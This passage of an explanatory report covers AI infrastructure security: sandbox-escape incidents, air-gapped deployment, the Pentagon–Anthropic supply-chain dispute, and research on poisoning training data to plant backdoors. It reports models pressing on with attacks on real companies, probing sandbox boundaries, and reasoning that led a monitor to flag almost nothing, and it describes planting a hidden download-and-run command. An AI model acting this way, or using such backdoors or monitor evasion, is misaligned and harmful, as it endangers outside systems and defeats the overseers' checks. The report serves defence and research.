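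Removing the onward connection closes both routes. The package server should hold only what staff have loaded onto it, and the name server should answer only for names on a fixed list and never forward a query. The test before each run can then include a request for a package that staff have not loaded and a lookup of a name that is not on the list, both of which should fail.

### Faulty infrastructure or a misbehaving model

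In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about their surroundings and were doing their assigned task. In September, it still named the configuration error as the immediate cause and believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it now judged the models' behaviour misaligned as well. It described two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real, and recklessness, in which it takes harmful actions to finish a narrow task.

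There is a good case for blaming the infrastructure, since models from four developers got out of test environments built by one company. Irregular adds that the site with the matching name had such weak security that most leading models could have broken in, and that the incident therefore shows little about any particular model. But the infrastructure better explains why the models were able to attack real systems than why they went ahead, since Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on.

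Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 also count against the July explanation. Researchers restarted the model partway through the recorded run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw single outputs from the run without the history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The research model's better behaviour may have been luck, since it continued the attack on most restarts. Anthropic had strong reasons to prefer its July account, which makes the revision more credible.

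The incidents therefore needed both an open connection and a model that would use it, but the connection is easier to fix. A working block on outgoing traffic would have stopped all four Claude incidents however the models behaved, and it also hinders a malicious package or a human intruder in the same environment. Better training only makes such incidents less likely. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. If the same improvement had applied to the six runs that Anthropic reported in July, two or three would still have gone wrong. The improvement might not carry over to real environments, because the exercise provokes misconduct and a model in it can correctly conclude that it is in a simulation.

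Model behaviour matters more once the obvious gaps are closed. A correctly configured sandbox can still contain an unknown flaw, as OpenAI's did, and a reckless model may look for it. Anthropic also gave its models tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking a simulated sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Behaviour also matters in tests that need the internet, because sealing the environment would defeat their purpose.

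Under Anthropic's changes, partners should confirm that a task is solvable, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere. Prompts should list the permitted targets and tell the model not to access the internet, rather than say it has no access, because a configuration error can make that false. Anthropic also regrets training Mythos 5 without exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its task. It had weak evidence at the time that these exercises made the model lazy.

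A model's biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it, which matters when choosing an alarm. One of Anthropic's language-model monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A firewall's record of outside connections doesn't depend on the model's explanation, so an alarm based on that record should be able to stop a run even when a monitor that reads the transcript flags nothing.

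## Air gaps, classified networks and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The sandboxes in the 2026 incidents relied on firewall rules, and a mistake in those rules left them connected to the internet. An air gap avoids this weakness because there is no link for a faulty rule to open. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories keep their most secret data on isolated networks, and many now want language models there too. A model can answer questions without the internet, but it is hard to bring in new weights and software without also bringing in something harmful.

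### Running a model with no outside connection

At two bytes per weight, Qwen3-235B takes up about 470 GB, so a portable drive can carry it onto an isolated network. A careful transfer has several steps:

1. Staff download the files to a staging machine that has internet access but no link to the isolated network. They scan the files and compare their hashes with the developer's.
2. They copy the files to a new encrypted drive and record its serial number and contents.
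3. A colleague connects the drive to a checking machine inside, scans it with different software and verifies the digital signatures.
4. The model runs on a test server until it passes the organisation's own tests.
5. The drive stays inside or goes to a shredder, so that it can't carry secrets out on its next trip.

The checking machine can verify a signature offline if it already holds the developer's public key. That key should arrive separately from the files, because an attacker who could replace both could make tampered files pass the check. An offline machine also can't look up whether the developer has withdrawn the key, so staff have to bring in lists of withdrawn keys.

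Organisations that need frequent transfers can install a one-way link, called a data diode. In the usual design, one side has a light source and the other has only a sensor, so nothing can travel back along the fibre, whatever the software does. Because the receiver can't request missing pieces of a file, the sender adds extra data for repairing errors, and the receiver checks the hash of the finished file.

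An inward link can deliver updates, and an outward link can send logs to a monitoring centre that cannot send commands back. If a network has both, an attacker who gets code in through the inward link may try to send data out through the outward one. CISA's definition of an air gap rules out any automated connection, so a network with even one of these links is not strictly air-gapped.

When a network has no outward link, all its logs stay on a server inside it. Someone with the right clearance has to read them there, and the developer's security team can't help unless staff carry a copy out.

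### A separate network or an isolated cloud region

People use "air-gapped" for two different arrangements. In one, an organisation runs the model on its own machines, on a network physically separate from the internet. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, runs OpenAI models this way on Venado, a supercomputer it moved to a classified network in 2025.

In the other arrangement, a cloud company runs a group of data centres cut off from its public cloud, and government customers connect over their own classified networks. Amazon opened one for US intelligence agencies in 2014, and Microsoft put GPT-4 into a similar one in 2024. Claude also reached classified work through other companies' systems. In November 2024, Anthropic and the defence software company Palantir announced that Claude would run in Palantir's software, on Amazon servers approved for secret information.

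The main difference is who holds the administrator accounts. An organisation that runs its own network decides when anything changes. In a cloud region, the cloud company's security-cleared employees maintain the hardware and install updates, probably faster than most customers could. Several agencies may also share the machines, so the barriers between containers and virtual machines matter again.

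A government that rents an isolated cloud region depends on at least two suppliers: the developer, which delivers the model's weights, and the cloud company, whose administrators may be able to replace those weights. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned only the developer.

### What the Pentagon feared

The US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms forbade using the models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026. On 3 March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

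For anyone who installs another company's model, the important part of this dispute is the technical question of whether a supplier can alter or disable a model already running on a government network.

The government's reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. He also warned that the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

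Michael's suspicion rested partly on one conversation, in which an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael as writing that the episode created "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. But the court in California found no sign that Anthropic had done anything to stop the operation. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

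The memorandum also accused Anthropic of wanting an approval role in military decisions. Michael later said this referred to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. That requirement would be awkward for a commander to accept, but it was contractual, and Claude would have kept answering even if no one called.

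### Anthropic's answer

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, gave the court a sworn account of how the models run. Anthropic's part in the deployment ends when it hands a model over to the department or one of its main contractors. After that, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see the department's prompts. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the scoring program can't block anything.

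Ramasamy also disputed the idea that a running model could drift. Its weights are fixed, so it doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change it, the company must train a replacement, which the cloud companies and the department test without Anthropic's supervision before approving it for use.

Ramasamy works for Anthropic, but the government offered nothing to contradict this evidence. The court for the Northern District of California wrote that the government "backed away from the thrust of their risk assessment", which had assumed that Anthropic could still access its models. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect.

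As far as the evidence goes, the answer to the technical question is therefore no for Claude Gov. The answer could be different if a supplier provided the inference server as well as the weights, because the server could contain a licence check that stops it on a set date, even behind an air gap. When a contractor uses the commercial Claude service over the internet, Anthropic controls the servers and can change the model or cut off access at any time. The commercial version also has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene.

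Courts on both sides of the dispute referred to cases in which Claude had refused government requests. Claude refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 because staff were using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The refusals were already part of the product the agency had chosen and did not result from anyone altering a running system.

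### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Last item in the list of harmful acts | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
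| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. She found no reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and noted that the department could have removed Claude through ordinary purchasing rules. She also held that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

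Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argues that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on restrictions that Anthropic admits it trains into Claude and that had stopped Claude from doing some tasks for government users. The dispute over the military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

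The two judges did not require a bad motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), they read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. On that reading, a developer that openly trains a model to refuse a task can be a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, considers the judges' reading far too broad.

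Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented for much the same reason. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, so Henderson read it as covering only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. In Henderson's view, the law was not meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of ...". Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

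The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the courts don't contradict each other about what a supply-chain risk is, but they disagree about why the government acted. In an extract published in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority points out that the department tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the contract talks failed.

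Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. The designation under section 4713 stands in the meantime. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling.

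### Control through the next version

The D.C. Circuit did not need to find that Anthropic could reach a deployed model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas suggested setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time" because the model would still be unpredictable. The later ruling added that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The department will want newer versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them.

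This is a better argument than the one in Michael's memorandum. It also better explains the department's decision to allow up to 180 days for removing Claude. A six-month delay would be strange if the military believed that Anthropic might switch off its software during an operation, but reasonable if it was worried about relying on future models.

But the argument applies to every developer, because any of them could train the next model to refuse more tasks or hide a backdoor in it. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. judges that the difference was trust, and pointed to a "very real prospect of new red lines". That may be a good reason to choose another supplier, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would secretly sabotage a model, because the company had stated its restrictions openly and offered to help the department move to a competitor.

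Open restrictions and hidden sabotage also call for different defences, so a threat model should list them separately even if one legal definition covers both. A department can find most refusals by testing a new model on its own typical tasks, but those tests could easily miss a backdoor. Lin observed that the government never explained in its record why its testing would be insufficient. The government could reasonably have argued that testing can miss backdoors, but that argument would have applied equally to Anthropic's competitors.

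No one in either case showed that a supplier had tampered with a model on a government network, so there is no intrusion to trace. A harmful version, if there were one, would arrive as an approved update. The department could limit the damage by keeping the last accepted version, refusing any replacement that fails its tests, and having a second company's model ready. These steps would prevent a disagreement about the next model from disabling the current one, though they would not force Anthropic to supply new models on the department's terms.

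### What an air gap stops, and what it lets through

An air gap would have stopped strangers from sending jobs to the open Ray clusters and kept the models in the 2026 tests from reaching real companies. A supplier can't send commands to an isolated model, and malicious code that gets inside can't fetch instructions or send back stolen passwords in the usual way.

An air gap makes stealing a model's weights much harder. Researchers have sent data out of isolated computers through sound, heat and flickering lights, but these channels are slow. At 1,000 bits a second, sending the 470 GB of Qwen3-235B would take about 119 years. A 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second, so an air gap protects small secrets less well than large ones. These methods also need malicious code on the isolated computer and a receiver nearby.

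Anything people deliberately carry across the air gap can still do harm. A backdoor that entered the weights during training crosses with the model, and it needs no contact with the attacker if its trigger is a phrase or date that turns up in ordinary work. A compromised update crosses too, and its hash and signature will both match if the developer's release pipeline was already compromised when it signed the files.

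Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the standard example of an attack that crossed an air gap. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, where the control systems had no internet connection. The worm could spread on USB drives, and most accounts hold that an infected drive or a contractor's equipment carried it in. It then changed the centrifuges' speed while showing operators normal readings, without orders from outside. Some of its files had valid digital signatures, made with keys apparently stolen from two Taiwanese companies. A signature check on files entering the plant's network would have accepted them unless it had already been updated to reject those keys.

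The transfer procedure can catch some of this. The checking machine should refuse to run programs from a drive and accept only the file types that staff expect. Two-person approval makes it harder for one employee to add a file. Neither would reliably stop an insider who works on the isolated network, has permission to read the weights and can smuggle out their own drive. Physical searches, locked ports and local logs do more against that person than the air gap does. The strongest attackers on RAND's scale also have the resources to recruit such a person, or to intercept a new drive before it reaches the building.

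### The price of isolation

Security fixes reach air-gapped networks late. In a hypothetical case where staff transfer updates every 30 days and then test them for 14, a fix would take an average of 29 days, including 15 waiting for the next transfer. A fix that just missed a transfer would take 44. By comparison, CISA's deadline for the Ray browser flaw was three days.

How much the delay matters depends on the flaw. A malicious website can't use the Ray flaw against a network that has no access to websites. But an attack on the flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit comes inside a container image, so it works just as well offline. An isolated network therefore needs a fast route for urgent fixes, and staff who can decide when to skip part of the testing.

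Deployed models also become outdated, because their knowledge stops at their training date and newer models overtake them. The government wants recent models. According to news reports cited in the California ruling, the National Security Agency began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model around April 2026, weeks after the designation. Each replacement requires another transfer and another round of tests, so an organisation has to choose between an older model it knows well and a better one it has barely tested.

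The last drawback is that fewer people can monitor the model. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic could search its own test records for further cases, but it can't do this for Claude Gov because it never sees the prompts. This protects military secrets, but it also means that only staff inside a classified network can notice if the model behaves badly or an employee misuses it.

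## Poisoned training data and the 250-document experiment

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by publishing text that a developer later collects for training. The backdoor is stored in the model's weights, so it crosses an air gap when they do. In the largest experiment on how much text this takes, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size tested. A later experiment, which planted a more dangerous behaviour and trained the models into finished agents, needed far more documents.

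### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest training set had 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They ran each combination of model size and training set size three times, with different random settings, at each of three poisoning levels (100, 250 and 500 documents), for a total of 72 runs.

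Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to train a model to write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. Few attackers would gain much from this, but researchers can measure the effect during training. They used perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

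The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so they made up a tiny share of the largest training set:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the 600-million-parameter model, which trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data. The two models' shares differed by a factor of about 22, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, about 620 times as many as the attack needed.

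The threshold for this attack lies between 100 and 250 documents, but the team tested no numbers in between to narrow it further. The team also tested another behaviour by resuming training of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights, and planting a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed.

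### Fine-tuning, and what clean training can undo

After this first stage, called pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of examples. Outside contractors often supply some of these examples, and a dishonest contractor could add a few poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test cases in which the attacker's behaviour appears. The rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

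They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to switch to German. Success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The formula they fitted to these results is

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples. As *β* grows, the exponent 0.9^*β* shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. According to the formula, raising *n* from 1,000 to 100,000 increases the *β* needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The team warns that other formulas would fit the data too, so this one is a summary of the results and a poor basis for predictions about much larger datasets.

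Clean data weakens a backdoor more when it comes after the poisoned data than when it is mixed in with it. When the Llama model was trained on all its poisoned examples first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Further clean pretraining also weakened the German backdoor in Pythia, but slowly, and the speed depended on how the team had mixed in the poison.

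The team also tried brief corrective training, with German questions answered in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 100 or more brought its success rate below 30%. In Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. This is close to a best case for the defender, because the examples corrected the behaviour the attacker had planted. Ordinary safety training might do the same for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, but a developer who doesn't know about an odd planted behaviour has no reason to write examples against it.

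The 250-document result therefore applies to models that have just finished pretraining. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives the further training models receive before release.

### A planted command in a command-line agent

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) followed a backdoor through that later training. The team built three models from scratch to the design of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Each trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, with up to 0.1% poison mixed in. The later training was all clean and consisted of example commands and conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and practice on tasks that a program could mark. Each finished model was a command-line agent, which turns a user's request into commands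 for a computer to run.

The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so one fixed command gives lasting and flexible access to the user's machine.

The team compared two triggers. One was a rare string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths would occur naturally on Anthropic's computers, so the attacker would need no contact with the agent after training. The test paths did not appear in the poisoned data, but they worked as well as paths that did.

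| Model size | Success with ordinary file path | Success with rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are averages over three runs with 0.1% poison. A prompt counts as a success if the agent produces the planted command at least once in 32 tries. This measure fits an attacker who can wait while many users make many requests. For one user making one request, the rate per try is more relevant. For the 4-billion-parameter model, that rate was 50.9% with the file path and 1.8% with the rare string.

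The rare string's hits must cluster on a minority of prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per try, 32 tries would produce at least one hit for about 44% of prompts (1 − 0.982^32 ≈ 0.44), but the actual figure was 10.5%. Most requests containing the string would therefore be safe however often someone repeated them.

The form of the poison mattered as much as the trigger. The successful documents were written like forum answers, manual pages or lists of software changes, and stated that a certain path or string calls for the command. The team also tried sample conversations in which an assistant carried out the command, but in the 4-billion model these reached only 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than something the model has learned as a fact. This is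 plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

### Whether the count or the share of poison matters

The main runs of the agent experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data, because every model trained on the same amount of text. At about 200 tokens per document, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is roughly 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish attack.

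The team also tried using far fewer poisoned documents, with a single run for each number. With 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0% at every model size tested, including the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary file path. These documents were shorter than the earlier ones, but length explains only part of the gap. At the 4-billion size, 2,500 documents with the rare string had a success rate of 1.4%, even though they contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than all the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment. The more complicated behaviour and the clean training afterwards are more likely reasons.

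Three of the runs come closest to separating the effect of the number of documents with the rare string from the effect of their share of the training data. All three used 50,000 such documents, but the larger models were trained on more clean text.

| Model size | Training text | Share of poison | Success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
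| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The three results differ more than they should if only the count mattered, and the smallest model does not have the highest result, as it should if only the share mattered. Model size changes along with everything else here, and single runs are unreliable. When the team repeated its 4-billion run at 0.1% with the same trigger, the results ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

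The evidence that an attack's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples is stronger for fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (2026) found this pattern again when it planted hidden data leaks in agents that use tools. It also found a limit on how many poisoned examples an attacker can usefully add, because the backdoor starts to fire without its trigger once they outnumber the clean ones.

Defenders should therefore plan around the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage, because even a small percentage of a dataset with trillions of tokens can be many documents. But the number an attacker needs depends heavily on what the model has to learn and on the training that follows. The popular claim that the 2025 result shows 250 documents can poison any model goes well beyond the evidence.

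### What these model sizes leave unknown

The largest model in the gibberish experiment had 13 billion weights, and the largest that went through an agent's full training had 4 billion. Saint-Luc's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion, about 18 times as many as the first and nearly 60 times as many as the second.

In Hu and colleagues' main runs with planted statements, attack success rose with each increase in model size, and they expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. They may be right, but another experiment points the other way. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026) planted a preference for one company over its rival in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Both results can be correct, because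 planting a mild preference is very different from planting a fixed command. Together they are a good reason not to extrapolate either trend to a model a hundred times larger.

The experiments also leave gaps beyond model size. Developers now commonly train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, and the gibberish experiment tested this only by doubling the data for its two smaller models. Many developers also add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on high-quality text, and nobody knows how that stage affects poisoning. Both experiments planted fixed responses or simple changes. A backdoor that makes a model write a subtle security flaw suited to each program would be more harmful and might take much more poison.

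Cost explains some of these gaps. Pretraining one 4-billion-parameter model took Hu and colleagues four and a half days on 16 NVIDIA H200 processors, and few developers would deliberately poison a flagship model for research. But a developer could get evidence at full scale for very little money by planting a few hundred documents that teach a harmless response to a secret phrase, then checking whether the finished model has learned it.

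### How poison gets into web datasets

Attackers also have to get their documents into the training set, and for years researchers assumed that they could. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do it. The first targets datasets that are lists of web addresses, usually of captioned images. An attacker buys lapsed domains on the list and serves poisoned content from them. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million. The researchers bought a few such domains and, without serving poisoned content, logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have corrupted. They called the attack split-view poisoning because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads from it get different content.

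The second way, frontrunning, exploits datasets that copy a public website at known times. English Wikipedia, for example, published a snapshot twice a month and copied its articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the edit would stay in the snapshot even though editors usually remove vandalism from the live site quickly. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of articles this way, although they expected editing limits and blocked accounts to keep the real figure well below that.

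They also looked for signs that anyone had already bought domains for this purpose. In two datasets they found only one suspicious case, a reseller whose site returned advertisements.

Graf and colleagues studied a wider route, comments on ordinary web pages. They estimated the chance that a comment reaches a training set by multiplying three figures. About 3.4% of pages in a large public web crawl had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters of one public dataset:

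0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000, which automated posting could manage. Matching the 500,000 documents of the agent experiment would mean trying about 370 million pages. Even the lower figure may be too low, because the comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments contain far less poison than 250 documents. For ethical reasons, the team simulated the posting instead of writing on real websites, where protection against automated comments might have blocked some of it.

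In all three routes, nobody checks who could have changed each piece of text between its publication and its use in training.

### Why a benchmark score does not reveal a backdoor

A model usually goes through standard tests before it is put into use. Hu and colleagues ran such tests after pretraining and averaged the scores on five benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, a difference that is almost certainly noise.

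As with MedQA, the questions didn't contain the trigger. After the final training, the poisoned agents never produced the planted command on 300 ordinary command-line tasks. On other tasks that resembled the attack but lacked the trigger, they produced it in at most 0.06% of tries. Adding more questions without the trigger would improve the estimate of the model's ability but wouldn't help detect the backdoor.

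A different test can help when the trigger is something ordinary, such as a company's file paths, but not when it is a rare string. The company can try a new agent on copies of its own files, in a sandbox that records every attempted download. The test would then include the company's file paths without anyone having to guess that they matter. The company would probably notice the backdoor within a few requests, since it activates on 50.9% of tries. The same test at any other company would find nothing, so a clean report from an outside evaluator is weak evidence that the agent is safe for the organisation an attacker has targeted.

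### Hashes, provenance records and trusted sources

The main official advice on protecting training data is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA encouraged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance in a notice of 22 May, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

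The agencies recommend defending against split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of the content at each listed address, so that downloaders can discard anything that has changed. The maintainers of six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined added hashes after the researchers contacted them, but three newer datasets came out without any.

The loss of usable images is a plausible reason for the omission. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded about 62% of the surviving images, most of which had probably just changed size or format. Looser hashes that ignore such changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a different image that still matches.

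Hashes don't protect against a planted comment, because the poisoned page may be the only version anyone recorded. The agencies concede that crawled web pages have no trusted original to compare with and no curator to catch bad edits. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while editors review it. They estimated that lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

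A provenance record is a log of where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. NSA and its partners want this record to be cryptographically signed and append-only, so that nobody can rewrite an entry unnoticed. The record can't be used to identify poisoned documents, since a poisoned document can have an accurate history. But if someone later discovers that a website hosted poisoned pages in March, the developer can use the record to find which models trained on pages from that site. Without it, the developer would have to search trillions of tokens or guess.

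Preferring trusted sources reduces the number of people who can add poison, but it also discards much of the web. The agencies suggest accepting crawled data only if it appears on many different websites, which would stop an attacker who controls one domain. This would be less effective against automated comments, which are meant to appear on many sites. The agencies advise organisations that can't carry out such checks not to train on crawled web data at all.

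Saint-Luc made none of these choices, because it downloaded a finished model. The agencies advise organizations in that position to ask the developer to certify that its training data contained no known compromised material. The word "known" weakens the promise considerably, since a developer that never checked could sign it honestly. The agencies also advise asking for evidence of how the developer filtered its data, which would be more useful. A digital signature on the weights can't replace that evidence, because a developer that didn't know its model was poisoned would still sign it.

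Later evidence weakens the guidance's suggestion to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. Five months after the guidance, Souly and colleagues found that a hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data had little effect when the poison was spread evenly through it. Training on clean data afterwards did help, so a developer with extra clean data should probably save some of it for the end of training.

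### Filtering and removing duplicates

Filters easily catch some poison, such as the random tokens in the gibberish experiment, which look nothing like normal writing. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training to improve its quality, and Graf and colleagues found that this also removed the poison from gibberish attacks. It kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims, because a good rewrite preserves a text's meaning.

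Existing quality filters don't check for poison. In Graf and colleagues' test, 5.5% of the pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of those with the original comments. The filters removed most of the poison only because they remove most web pages of this kind. A rule aimed at the weakness itself, such as removing reader comments before the text enters the dataset, would work better, but it would be hard to apply to discussion forums, where nearly everything is a comment.

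Filters that search for harmful content can also miss poisoned examples. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuned models on data that included a few harmful questions, each followed by a trigger word and the one-word answer "Sure". The training data contained no harmful answers. In datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, about 50 poisoned ones were enough to make some openly available models answer new harmful questions whenever the trigger appeared. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually wrote only "Sure". A filter on questions could have caught these examples, but one that checked only the answers would have passed them all.

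Removing duplicates is easy and worth doing for other reasons, but it did not affect whether planted comments survived in Graf and colleagues' test. It would probably do little in the agent experiment either, where a language model wrote the documents on 10,000 topics in 50 styles. That gives 500,000 combinations, so an attacker doesn't need to repeat a text.

How good a filter must be depends on the attack. If an attacker gets 5,000 gibberish documents into a dataset, the filter would have to remove 95% of them to leave 250, a number that still worked at every model size, and 98% to leave 100. Hu and colleagues argue that filters against their own attack would also need to catch nearly everything, but their results are more encouraging. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, cutting the poison by 90% reduced the success rate from 20.0% to 0.8%. They ran each dose only once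 and did not repeat the test with the more dangerous file path. Still, an imperfect filter may be useful against attacks that need a lot of poison.

### Scanning a finished model

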